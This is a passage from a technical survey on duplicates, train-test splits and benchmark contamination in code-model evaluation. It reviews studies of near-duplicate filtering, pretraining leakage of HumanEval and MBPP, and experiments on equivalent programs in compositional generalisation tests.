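| Strings in code completion | PHOG | 43.9 | 25.6 | 42 |
| Method names | code2vec | 51.0 | 44.7 | 12 |

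Duplication affected results for names and strings most. A name that one programmer made up is hard to guess unless a copy of the file is in the training data. Common punctuation is easy to predict either way, so a score averaged over all tokens hides much of the effect.

Part of each drop may occur because removing the duplicated files also removes boilerplate from the test set. Boilerplate may be easier to predict than other code, even for a model that has never seen a copy.

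Allamanis also varied the size of the small neural network's internal vectors. Duplicates raised the network's score more when the vectors were larger, presumably because it used the extra capacity to memorise the duplicates. A comparison between two models on duplicated data can therefore favour the one that memorises better.

Recent measurements show that the problem persists, though its pattern varies. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, ran Allamanis's detector on SecretBench, a dataset for training models to spot passwords and keys left in code. They compared the 200 characters on either side of each candidate secret. Of 97,479 samples, 69.3% were exact copies of another sample, 8.7% were near-duplicates, and 22% were unique.

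They then trained models on a subset of 23,352 samples. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | All samples | One copy of each exact duplicate | Tested on unique samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| GraphCodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

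The pretrained GraphCodeBERT's performance dropped least, although it is the largest of the three models. Allamanis found the effect of size by enlarging a single design, and it evidently doesn't carry over to comparisons between designs. The random forest looked nearly as good as GraphCodeBERT on the full data, but the gap between them was three times as wide on unique samples.

Duplicates also remain in datasets assembled from curated sources. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) examined seven collections of security flaws paired with their fixes. In one, CVEfixes, 54% of the pairs were redundant once whitespace was removed.

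### Splitting by project

Files in one project share authors, conventions and copied code, so assigning whole projects to training or test keeps many near-duplicates on the same side of the split. In Java-Large, this reduced the proportion of test files with a near-duplicate in training from 24.1% to 8.9%. The remaining 8.9% had near-duplicates in other projects.

*Idioms* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025) explains why a project split also needs a near-duplicate filter. Its models turn compiled programs back into C source code and are trained on GitHub projects, many of which are old versions or lightly modified copies of popular ones. Exact matching misses such copies, so a project split alone could put one version in the training set and another in the test set. The project split is still needed after filtering, because a model can learn a project's naming habits and data types from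 some of its files and reuse them on the rest. The paper cites earlier work on a related task, predicting variable names, which found that failing to split by project inflated results by 200% to 300%.

Dramko and colleagues filtered with MinHash, a fast way to estimate Jaccard similarity without comparing every pair of documents in full. It usually works on shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, five tokens. The program puts all possible shingles in a random order and records which of a document's shingles comes first. The chance that two documents have the same first shingle equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating this with a few hundred orders gives a good estimate. Dramko and colleagues treated all the C files in a repository as one document and kept one repository from each group of similar ones before splitting by project.

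*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) supports using both. The study fine-tuned models to detect security flaws in Java methods. The F1 score of one model, UniXcoder, fell from 0.446 on a random split to 0.298 on a project split. Removing near-duplicates at a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 gave a split equivalent to the random one. Any gain UniXcoder got from seeing other methods in the same project therefore didn't come mainly from near-copies of that kind.

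A fork is formally a separate repository, so splitting by repository can put a project and its fork on opposite sides. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026) therefore kept forks and other related repositories on the same side of the split. For models that saw only the code changes, this lowered F1 by 16% to 28% compared with a random split.

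A project split also measures something different, namely transfer to projects the model has never seen, which may not be what a tool's users need. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicts how long lines of code will survive before someone deletes them. Concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model puts in the right order, was 0.83 when the split was by file and about 0.75 when it was by the commit that added the lines. A split by repository gave the lowest figures.

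A project split isn't designed to test composition. Two unrelated projects can both contain `sorted(xs)[:3]`, so the split doesn't ensure that any combination of operations is new. Collected code therefore needs a surface key to hold out the combination, in addition to the measures against copying.

### Copies smaller than a file

A file-level filter can miss a short passage that occurs in two otherwise different files. Allamanis deliberately ignored such passages because programmers who use a completion tool also repeat a few lines now and then. But when a model has to generate only a few lines, such a passage may be the entire answer.

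Ciniselli, Pascarella and Bavota (2022), in *To What Extent do Deep Learning-based Code Recommenders Generate Predictions by Cloning*, tested how often this leads to copied output. They hid a block of two to six statements in each of thousands of Java methods and trained a small T5 model to fill it in. A method with two such blocks produces two examples, and each contains the block hidden in the other. They therefore kept all examples from one method on the same side of the split.

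They trained four versions of the model on data filtered with Allamanis's detector with increasing strictness. The mildest filter used his thresholds of 0.8 and 0.7. The strictest used 0.3 and 0.2 and cut the data from 838,000 methods to 273,000. They then searched the training data for clones of the model's output.

About 10% of the predictions were exact clones of training code, and about 80% were clones when differences in names and types were ignored. Both shares fell steeply with length. For the model with the most exact clones, the exact-clone share was 12.5% for predictions of at least two lines, 2.3% for at least three and 0.1% for at least five. Stricter filtering reduced exact cloning but made little difference to clones with changed names.

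The 80% is weak evidence of copying, because two short lines that create an object and call a method on it have the same structure in many programs. A programmer who had never seen the training data would write such clones too. But the 80% does show that most of these short answers required no new template, so scores on them are a poor measure of composition.

The exact clones matter more for evaluation. About 12% of them were correct, compared with about 3% of all predictions. Ciniselli and colleagues suggest this is probably because some hidden blocks also appeared word for word in training, inside methods that differed overall. This happened even under the strictest filter, so checking whole methods for duplicates did not keep the answers out of training.

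Shared code can also appear on both sides of a split that holds out whole tasks. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) separates training and test data by assignment, but different assignments may start from the same project skeleton, and contest participants reuse their own scaffolding.

### Which filter catches which change

Split keys and near-duplicate detectors have different blind spots, because a key requires equality and a detector only enough similarity.

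| Change to the copy | Passes | Caught by |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | Exact text; detectors if there are many new names | Key with renamed identifiers |
| Changed constants | Exact text and renamed identifiers; detectors if there are many changes | Key with masked constants |
| Reordered statements | All the surface keys, in general | Detector that ignores order; comparison of dependencies |
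| A few added or removed lines | Surface keys, if the lines change the operations | MinHash or Allamanis's detector |
| A copied helper function in a different file | Keys and detectors applied to whole files | The same checks on single functions; search for shared passages |

The two detectors respond differently to renaming. Suppose someone renames a variable that occurs at four well-separated places in a 100-token function. Each occurrence changes five of the function's 96 shingles, so the two versions share 76 out of 116, a similarity of 0.66, which is below the common MinHash threshold of 0.7. Allamanis's detector compares the sets of distinct names and literals, and the rename changes only one of these. If the function has 20, the two versions share 19 out of 21, a similarity of 0.90, which is well above the threshold.

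Ignoring token order helps a detector match programs that differ only in the order of their statements. Dramko and colleagues give the example of `x++; y++;` and `y++; x++;`, which do the same thing and contain the same tokens. To score their models, they use a more precise method that compares which operations depend on the results of which others.

Ignoring order is also risky in a test of composition. `rev(srt(xs))` and `srt(rev(xs))` contain the same names but behave differently, and an experimenter may want them on opposite sides of the split. Allamanis's detector skips files with fewer than 20 identifiers, so it would not remove programs this short, but it would flag two long programs as duplicates if they differed only in such a reordering. Anyone who applies it to longer programs should check which combinations it removes.

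Searching for shared passages can find copied helper functions that a comparison of whole files misses. After near-duplicate removal, Chopra still found a median of 4.5% of a repository's source inside passages of at least 128 bytes that also occurred in its other files. Splitting by project keeps those passages on one side, but helpers that programmers copy between projects can still end up on both.

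Several current datasets make this work easier. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, which covers 224 million GitHub repositories, stores identical files only once and gives near-duplicates a shared group number, based on five-token shingles and a similarity threshold of 0.7. An experimenter can use that number as a split key, just as they would use a template. Chains of similar files can put unrelated files in the same group. Deleting all but one file per group would then discard unrelated files, but a split only keeps them on the same side.

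A dataset described as "deduplicated" may still contain near-duplicates. *UltraData-Code* (2026) keeps half of the files in each near-duplicate group. If a group has ten files, five remain, and a random split would probably put some on each side. Near-duplicate detectors can also compare a test set with a model's pretraining data. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) does this for 83 benchmarks, with developers checking each suspected match by hand. Neither kind of check is designed to find semantic duplicates, which solve the same problem with different wording or code.

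### When duplicates belong in the test

Allamanis recommends that a test resemble the code a tool will process in use, which sometimes means keeping duplicates. Programmers paste copied files whole, so a completion tool rarely has to predict them token by token, and duplicates in its test would inflate its score. But the developers of JsNice, which restores meaningful variable names in JavaScript, told Allamanis that users often submit code bundled with various versions of common libraries. A test without duplicates would understate how well JsNice works for those users.

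This exception covers claims about usefulness. To support a claim that a model can compose new programs, an evaluation has to exclude duplicates, however common they are in practice, because a model can recognise a familiar library without composing anything.

Since every filter misses some duplicates, Allamanis also advises researchers to run a baseline that can only memorise, such as nearest neighbour. For each test item, nearest neighbour returns the answer of the most similar training item. An unexpectedly good score suggests that duplicates remain. The SQL system that could only fill in templates from training served the same purpose for query splits.

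Loose and colleagues ran a related check with a classifier that uses only word statistics. On a random split, it reached an F1 of 0.62, against 0.64 for CodeBERT, a pretrained code model. When they kept related repositories on the same side of the split, the scores fell to 0.47 for the classifier and 0.53 for CodeBERT. Word statistics alone were therefore enough to achieve most of CodeBERT's score on the random split.

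The nearest-neighbour baseline is especially easy to interpret on a surface-form split scored by execution, because it can only return programs from training. If one passes, either the tests are too weak or the item didn't require a new program.

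## Equivalent problems in the data of pretrained models

Removing near-duplicates or holding out templates does not change the data a model was pretrained on. Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a pretrained model on five of the six list programs from the running example and holds out the one that sorts a list and then reverses it. The split passes the atom check, but Python programmers often write `sorted(xs)[::-1]`, so the held-out program almost certainly appeared many times in the pretraining data, even though it is absent from the fine-tuning data.

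Public benchmarks have the same problem, because their questions and answers are on the web. Most of the evidence comes from two sets of short Python tasks. Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 tasks in HumanEval by hand to test Codex, and crowd workers wrote the 974 in MBPP.

### Base models that recite the test

In the simplest kind of leak, the pretraining data contains the test problems themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four public base models for this. Base models have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model was shown a few solved examples and a test problem, then allowed to keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other test problems that were not in the prompt. The paper counted a HumanEval problem as leaked only if the model reproduced its full description and reference solution, ignoring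 differences in capitalisation and spacing. The table gives the percentage of problems leaked.

| Base model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 7.9 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

ERNIE reproduced a typo, "examble". When the researchers marked every leaked problem wrong, its HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%. The 3.7% is a lower bound on its ability, since it could presumably have solved many of those problems without the leak.

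The leak counts are also a lower limit on what the models had seen. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but more thorough tests, so a model that can recite nearly all of HumanEval has seen the problems in both. ERNIE's figure for HumanEval+ is low, probably because HumanEval+ has its own reference solutions and only word-for-word matches count as leaks. A figure of zero therefore doesn't show that the training data contained none of the benchmark's problems.

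### Reference solutions in public code

When the training data are public, researchers can search them directly. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched the Pile and the Stack for the reference solutions to HumanEval and 500 MBPP problems. They first compared each solution with every passage of the same length, counting the character edits needed to turn one into the other. They then compared the 500 closest passages with the solution using Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student code that matches syntax trees and ignores names. They kept the higher of the two similarity scores and took a score of 100 to mean that a model trained on the collection had seen the solution.

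By this measure, the Pile contained 12.2% of the HumanEval solutions and 3.6% of the MBPP solutions. The Stack contained 18.9% and 20.8%, although its makers had already removed text that matched either benchmark.

StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the MBPP problems whose solutions were in its training data and 33.8% of the others. The first group might have been easier, so Riddell and colleagues checked how CodeGen-NL, a model of similar size trained on the Pile, did on those problems. It solved 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole, so they were not easier for a model whose training data lacked most of their solutions. This check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions found in the Pile are also in the Stack.

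The Dolos score compares surface form, although Riddell and colleagues call it semantic. Two functions scored 100 even though one counts the numbers in a list that are at least zero and the other counts those that are at most zero. The score can also miss a correct solution that uses a different method. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low.

Training on a solution doesn't guarantee success either. One MBPP problem asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on. StarCoderBase's training data contained similar code at least ten times, but the model wrote a loop that adds up every number below n. It had not learned to associate the code with the description. A search for leakage should therefore compare problem descriptions as well as code.

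### Searching Olmo 3 for equivalent problems

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues made this comparison for Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They looked for semantic duplicates of 257 MBPP problems and 468 problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate if its solution was enough to solve a test item, and they call training on such items soft contamination.

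1. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages, about 260 GB in total. An embedding model turned each piece of text into a vector, so that texts with similar content had similar vectors.
2. For each test problem, they selected 100 candidates from each of five training datasets, either the closest ones or a random sample from the closest 0.1%.
3. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each candidate posed the same task or a more general one.
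4. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that the first had accepted.

Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they labelled exact or equivalent. It missed 16.5% of the MBPP pairs and 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates.

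Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, but the share of problems with at least one duplicate could be too high, because a single false match is enough to count a problem. The judge wrongly accepted 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs. If such errors were independent, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would get at least one false match 99% of the time. The recheck should have removed many of these, and 90% of the MBPP problems had a duplicate even when only the closest matches counted, far more than such errors could produce. A large majority of MBPP problems therefore have equivalents in the data, but the figure of exactly 100% is less reliable.

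### What counts as an equivalent problem

One of the pairs they found shows how broad the definition is. The MBPP problem asks for the largest amount by which 0s outnumber 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training problem asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second. For example, the string "10010" becomes [−1, 1, 1, −1, 1], and the answer is 2.

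A model that has learned only the training problem still has to find this translation and combine it with a known algorithm. A test of composition is supposed to measure this ability, so it is debatable whether this pair should count as leakage.

Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 duplicates by type. They found that 43% of those for MBPP and 63% of those for CodeForces had the same algorithm but a different problem statement. Near-verbatim restatements made up only 2% and 15%, respectively. Another 23% of the MBPP duplicates posed a more general problem, and 8% used a different programming language.

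Other pairs match perfectly but are too simple to matter much. One MBPP problem is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line function in C. (The C code is wrong because `4/3` is integer division and gives 1, so the result is a quarter too small.) Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) argue in *TRACER* that overlap in basic arithmetic or simple list operations is not meaningful leakage, since such tasks appear in every tutorial. Their detector discards these pairs, which made up 19% of those it had flagged.

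This objection is even stronger in a test of composition, where every atom is supposed to occur in training. The formula for a sphere is then no more a leak than `sorted` is. But many MBPP problems are little more than atoms, so a high score on them is weak evidence of compositional generalisation even if the training data are clean.

### What the standard filters miss

Developers usually filter training data by searching for runs of text that also occur in a benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each filter removed.

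| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Matching runs of 50 characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| Matching runs of 13 words or tokens, as for GPT-3 | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's filter | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash with matching runs of 13 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Code clone detection | not run | 0.21 |
| Code embeddings | not run | 0.20 |
| All combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

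The comparison somewhat understates how effective the filters are, because the Olmo team had already filtered out some of what such methods can catch. Even so, no single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the remaining pairs.

Text matching also removes harmless code. *CIDR* (2026), a collection of industrial source code, excluded every file that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark solution. This removed 907 files, 380 of which matched a single problem because they used a common way of splitting a list in PHP. The paper describes most of the matches as generic idioms rather than copied solutions.

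*K2-Horizon* (2026) still uses text matching. It searches for shared runs of eight words or tokens, and acknowledges that this will not find paraphrased or translated items. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a newer method for post-training data, in which similarity measures select candidates and a language model checks them. The method removed 20,671 samples that matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. The developers tested it on contamination they had planted, so its success with natural duplicates is less certain.

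Di and colleagues labelled 540 pairs of programming tasks by hand and compared detectors on them. Three earlier methods found between 17% and 58% of the related pairs, with an adaptation of Riddell and colleagues' method finding 57%. TRACER found 91%. Part of this difference comes from how "related" was defined, because nearly half of the related pairs had different goals and shared only their core logic, and not all of the earlier methods were built to detect such pairs.

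### Training on duplicates of MBPP

To measure how much duplicates raise a score, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of the MBPP problems, then tested it on the originals of both halves. One version of the model was trained on exact duplicates, which were the original problems. A second was trained on semantic duplicates, for which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new descriptions and different Python solutions that had to pass the original tests. A third was trained on existing items that were not duplicates but had embeddings close to those of MBPP problems.

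HumanEval, a related benchmark, served as a control because accuracy on it should not improve if the model has learned only about MBPP. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard errors.

| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 ± 3.4 | 55.3 ± 3.9 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 ± 3.3 | 48.8 ± 3.5 | 49.2 ± 3.9 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 ± 3.4 | 53.6 ± 3.4 | 67.0 ± 3.7 |
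| Similar items that are not duplicates | – | 48.8 ± 3.5 | 53.1 ± 3.9 |

Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the unseen half, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. The 7.2-point gain is about 1.5 times its standard error if the two scores are treated as independent, so it could be chance. The rise of 11.7 points on HumanEval is better supported.

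Spiesberger and colleagues call generalisation shallow when gains extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their other experiments mostly fit this description. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, exact and semantic duplicates each raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves without improving the control, although the model's accuracy on the control was close to chance. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, only exact duplicates helped.

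Code is the exception, since the gain carried over to HumanEval and was larger there than on MBPP. The most natural explanation is that the model became better at writing short Python functions. It had trained on several tested solutions to each problem, with a comment above every line, and this variety may teach a model more than repeating a single solution would. Similar items that were not duplicates did not produce this gain, but they came from the existing training data and may have had plainer or poorer solutions. A fairer comparison would have Claude write equally varied solutions to unrelated Python problems. If those raised HumanEval scores just as much, the gain would have little to do with duplicates.

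HumanEval may also be too similar to MBPP to be a good control. Both ask for short Python functions that often process lists or strings, so duplicates of one may be near-duplicates of the other. The experiment can't separate the effect of this overlap from a general improvement in programming.

A model may do well on the held-out templates of a surface-form split because its pretraining data included equivalents of other problems in the same dataset, even if it included none of the test items. Removing only direct duplicates of the test items would then leave much of the advantage. But if the model learned general programming skill from those equivalents, the advantage is legitimate and should not be counted as leakage.

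### Ways to limit the problem

Open training data are the best available remedy, because researchers can check each test item against them and report accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar combinations. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (Peng, Uselis and colleagues) does this for models that match images with text. On synthetic data, accuracy fell steadily as fewer of the tested pairings appeared in training. But searching a full pretraining set takes a lot of computation, and most leading models do not come with their data. Judging models by leaks that only open data can reveal would also put developers who publish their data at a disadvantage.

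For closed models, researchers have to infer leakage from behaviour. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a stand-in model on some benchmark problems and train a classifier to distinguish its answers to those problems from its answers to the rest. They then apply the classifier to the suspect model. The classifier found more than 65% of 108 problems known to be in the training data of StarCoder, an open code model. It is designed to detect benchmark problems that the model was trained on directly, so it may not flag a problem even if the model was trained on many equivalents.

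Newly written problems published after a model's training cutoff avoid word-for-word leaks, but they can still repeat old ideas. For example, one CodeForces problem is to count the pairs of positions i and j in a permutation where the product of the two values is divisible by i × j. A problem in Olmo 3's training data is the same task for any list of positive integers.

Changing known problems takes less work than writing new ones. Qin and colleagues tested two models on 89 software tasks and on versions with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the models had overfitted to the original tasks. The altered tasks may also be harder, and measuring how much harder would require a model known not to have seen the originals.

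An invented language goes further, because its programs cannot have appeared in pretraining. Sun and colleagues ran the closest experiments, using nonsense words on GeoQuery, SCAN and COGS. In an invented programming language, `rev(srt(xs))` might become `blick(dax(xs))`. A model that works out what the new names mean could still translate the task into Python and rely on combinations it already knows. A low score would also be ambiguous, since the strange names might have caused it. Training a small model from scratch, as in the DeepCoder experiments, removes both problems but shows little about large pretrained models.

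Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a control benchmark next to the main one, because a gain on the main benchmark but not the control suggests shallow generalisation. Their own MBPP result shows the limits of this check for code. Semantic duplicates raised the control score more than the main score, so anyone who saw only the two scores would have taken the gain for general improvement. That interpretation may be correct, but the control could not have shown it to be wrong.

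### Whether shallow generalisation is enough

Spiesberger and colleagues raise a fundamental objection to their own work. Developers may no longer need models that handle unfamiliar problems, because they can add every common task to the training data. If the resulting models are useful, it may not matter that their generalisation is shallow. The researchers accept this as a valid goal but want developers to state it, since people usually interpret test scores on the assumption that training and test data are separate. They also doubt that filling in between known cases is always as good as generalising beyond them, even when a model does it well.

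The objection has some force for everyday programming, especially as the gains on code carried over to a second benchmark. A user who needs to flatten a list doesn't care whether the model has seen an equivalent problem. That matters more when a request falls outside what training covered and the failure is hard to notice, as with the wrong SQL queries that ran without an error.

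## Different programs that compute the same function

Even if no sequence of operations appears in both the training and test sets, the same function can appear in both. In the running example, doubling a list and then reversing it gives the same result as reversing it and then doubling it. If "dbl, rev" is in the training set and "rev, dbl" is in the test set, the model is tested on a function it has already seen in training.

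Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences of operations composition-equivalent if they give the same output on every input considered. Sequences that are equivalent to one another form an equivalence class. The degree of shared equivalences measures how much a split is affected:

$$\delta = \frac{\text{number of test compositions with an equivalent in training}}{\text{number of test compositions}}$$

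Suppose an experimenter trains a model on "dbl, rev", "dbl, srt" and "rev, srt", and tests it on the same pairs in the opposite order.

| Test program | What it computes | Equivalent in training |
|---|---|---|
| rev, dbl | The list doubled and reversed | dbl, rev |
| srt, dbl | The list doubled, in ascending order | dbl, srt |
| srt, rev | The list in descending order | None |

All three test sequences are new, but two have an equivalent in training, so the degree is 2/3. The third has none, because "rev, srt" just sorts the list in ascending order. A model that ignored the order of operations would score 67% on this test.

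A split key that ignores the order of operations would keep both orders on the same side of the split. It doesn't help when every program uses the same operations. In Pruthi and colleagues' main experiment, for example, the programs are the 720 possible orders of six operations, so this key would put them all in one group.

### Two datasets of six operations

Pruthi and colleagues trained small three-layer Transformers from scratch. Each model receives a random string of six different letters and the names of the operations in order, and has to write the output.

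In the first dataset, each operation is a lookup table that replaces every letter with another one. The tables are random, so two different sequences of operations almost never compute the same function. The researchers compared all pairs of sequences on 1,000 strings and found no duplicates.

The second dataset uses string operations, and the model receives two strings because two of the operations combine them. The operations sort the letters, shift each letter one place along the alphabet, keep only the vowels, return the most frequent letter, join two strings, or list the distinct letters found in either string. Many sequences of these operations compute the same function. For example, keeping the vowels and then sorting always gives the same result as sorting and then keeping the vowels.

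A direct model learns only from the final output, while a step-by-step model also learns to write the result of each operation before the final answer. Both kinds were trained on 80% of the sequences of a given length, from two to six operations. An answer counted as correct only if the whole output was correct. On new strings with sequences seen in training, the models scored 90% to 100%. The table shows their scores on new sequences of the same length.

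| Dataset | Direct models | Step-by-step models |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | 0% at every length | Near perfect |
| Lookup tables with a do-nothing operation | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| String operations | Well above zero, especially with four to six operations | Near perfect |
| String operations with a do-nothing operation | Near perfect | Near perfect |

Adding the do-nothing operation, which returns its input unchanged, gives each program equivalents that differ only in where that operation appears, and a random split puts many of these in training. The operation doesn't make the lookup tables any easier to combine, but these equivalents were enough to take direct models from complete failure to near-perfect scores. On both datasets without the do-nothing operation, 12-layer networks gave similar results to the small ones.

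### Accuracy as sharing increases

Pruthi and colleagues started with training and test sets that shared no equivalence classes. To vary the degree of sharing, they then swapped about half of the members of some test classes for members of training classes. The table shows direct models' accuracy on programs with all six string operations.

| Test programs with an equivalent in training (%) | 0 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
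|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 0.4 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 44.9 | 78.2 |

Accuracy also rose with sharing in a fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained language model, but the rise was far from proportional. At 50% sharing, the models solved at most a fifth of the test programs that had an equivalent in training, even assuming they solved none of the others. Accuracy was lower for small classes, probably because they gave the models too few examples to learn from.

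With six lookup tables and one do-nothing operation, each class of equivalent programs has seven members, one for each place the do-nothing operation can go. Models had to see at least four or five of the seven before they could solve the rest. A model that had learned the general rule that this operation does nothing would need to see only one, so these models seem to have learned the equivalence largely class by class.

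Repeated evidence also mattered in a related experiment by Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. The task was to compute a fixed function of three symbols, in which the first two affect the answer only through an intermediate result. A model can learn that two opening pairs are interchangeable if they give the same answer when followed by the same third symbol.

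With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to link every test item to a training item through at least one such match. Yet the model needed about 20,000 examples to solve the whole test, and it learned items sooner when they had more matches. It stayed at chance on items that no chain of matches could reach. The amount of data required grew as the number of symbols to the power of 2.26, so doubling the symbols required nearly five times as many examples. Making the model 20 times larger did not change this exponent.

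### Direct models that do compose

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models fail on compositions that compute a new function, and that many earlier successes may be artefacts of how researchers built their tests. They took the idea of random lookup tables from *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023). The results in that paper support their conclusion but also show its limits.

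In Ramesh and colleagues' main experiment, a program has five positions. Each position either applies one of its own four lookup tables or does nothing, which gives 3,125 possible programs. The table shows direct models' accuracy on all 3,125 programs, including those used for training. The last column shows what a model would score if it memorised the training programs and guessed on the rest. A guess is right 10% of the time because the score counts individual symbols and there are ten possible symbols.

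| Programs in training | Accuracy (%) | Memorising and guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 13 |
| 500 | 21 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 39 |
| 2,000 | 66 | 68 |

The accuracies are no evidence of composition, because memorising and guessing would do at least as well. Pruthi and colleagues suggest two reasons why the accuracies look like partial success. The first is that the average includes training programs, which alone is enough to explain the figures. The second is that the do-nothing option creates equivalent programs, but that can't be right for this experiment. Each lookup table can occur in only one position, so moving the do-nothing operation would not give another permitted program for the same function.

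Ramesh and colleagues also report a result that equivalence cannot explain. They combined each of 25 lookup tables with each of 25 fixed ways of rearranging the symbols. A direct model trained on 250 of the 625 combinations scored 99% over all of them, which means at least 98% on the new ones. Almost any two combinations differ on most inputs, so the model could not have scored this well by reusing a function from training. When both operations were lookup tables, training on 500 of the 625 combinations was not enough.

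Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the first kind of pair is easier because one operation changes which symbols appear and the other changes where they appear. They also explain that direct composition is hard in general because the model has to apply all the operations in a single pass through its layers. To apply F and then G, it needs G in a later layer than F, so to handle the opposite order as well, it needs another copy of F after G. A step-by-step model needs only one copy of each because it can output the result of one operation and apply the next in a new pass.

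Still, they proved that a Transformer with one layer per operation can compose lookup tables directly. The direct models therefore failed because training did not find this solution, and different training might find it.

*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how much training settings can matter. Its four operations add 5, 1, −2 or −8 to a number. Two additions give the same result in either order, so you normally can't tell from a correct answer whether a model composed them or reused the answer for the opposite order.

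To tell copying from composing, the researchers deliberately gave one training pair the wrong answer. For "add −2, then add −8", the training data subtracted 6 instead of 10. They held out the opposite order, "add −8, then add −2", and trained on the other 14 pairs with correct answers. On the held-out pair, a model that copies from the reversed pair subtracts 6, and a model that composes the two steps subtracts 10. No training pair subtracts 10, so a model that composes also produces a function it never saw in training.

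Direct models tended to copy when their random starting weights were large and to compose when those weights were small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with small weights learns the four additions separately because that is the simplest solution for it, while a network with larger weights learns the ten unordered pairs. They reported the best result from nine learning rates for each setting, so the experiment shows that both outcomes are possible but not how often each would occur in ordinary training.

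Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) also found reuse inside models. They trained small Transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The models used the same internal module whether they received the numbers directly or through variables, and they could handle new combinations of variables and numbers. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that large language models sometimes compute a detectable intermediate result and sometimes go straight to the answer.

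The failure on lookup tables is therefore real, but it doesn't extend to every operation or every way of training a direct model.

### Programs that agree on some inputs

Two programs can also agree on some inputs and differ on others. In the string dataset, sorting and shifting give the same result in either order unless the string contains a z, which the shift turns into an a. Each string is six different random letters, so the two orders agree about 77% of the time. Joining two strings gives the same result as taking their union only when the strings have no letter in common, which happens about 17% of the time.

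An experimenter has to decide how much two programs must agree to count as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues link two programs that agree on more than 1% of 1,000 random inputs, and they put programs connected by a chain of links in the same class. The next table shows how direct models' accuracy changes with this threshold (all figures in percent).

| Agreement required | Accuracy, no classes shared | Accuracy, all classes shared |
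|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 70 |
| 25 | 8 | 73 |
| 50 | 28 | 84 |
| 75 | 68 | 88 |
| 95 | 84 | 91 |

With the equivalence threshold set at 95% of inputs, direct models score 84% on a test that supposedly shares no functions with training. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this score to undetected partial equivalence, since a test program can still agree with a training program on up to 95% of inputs.

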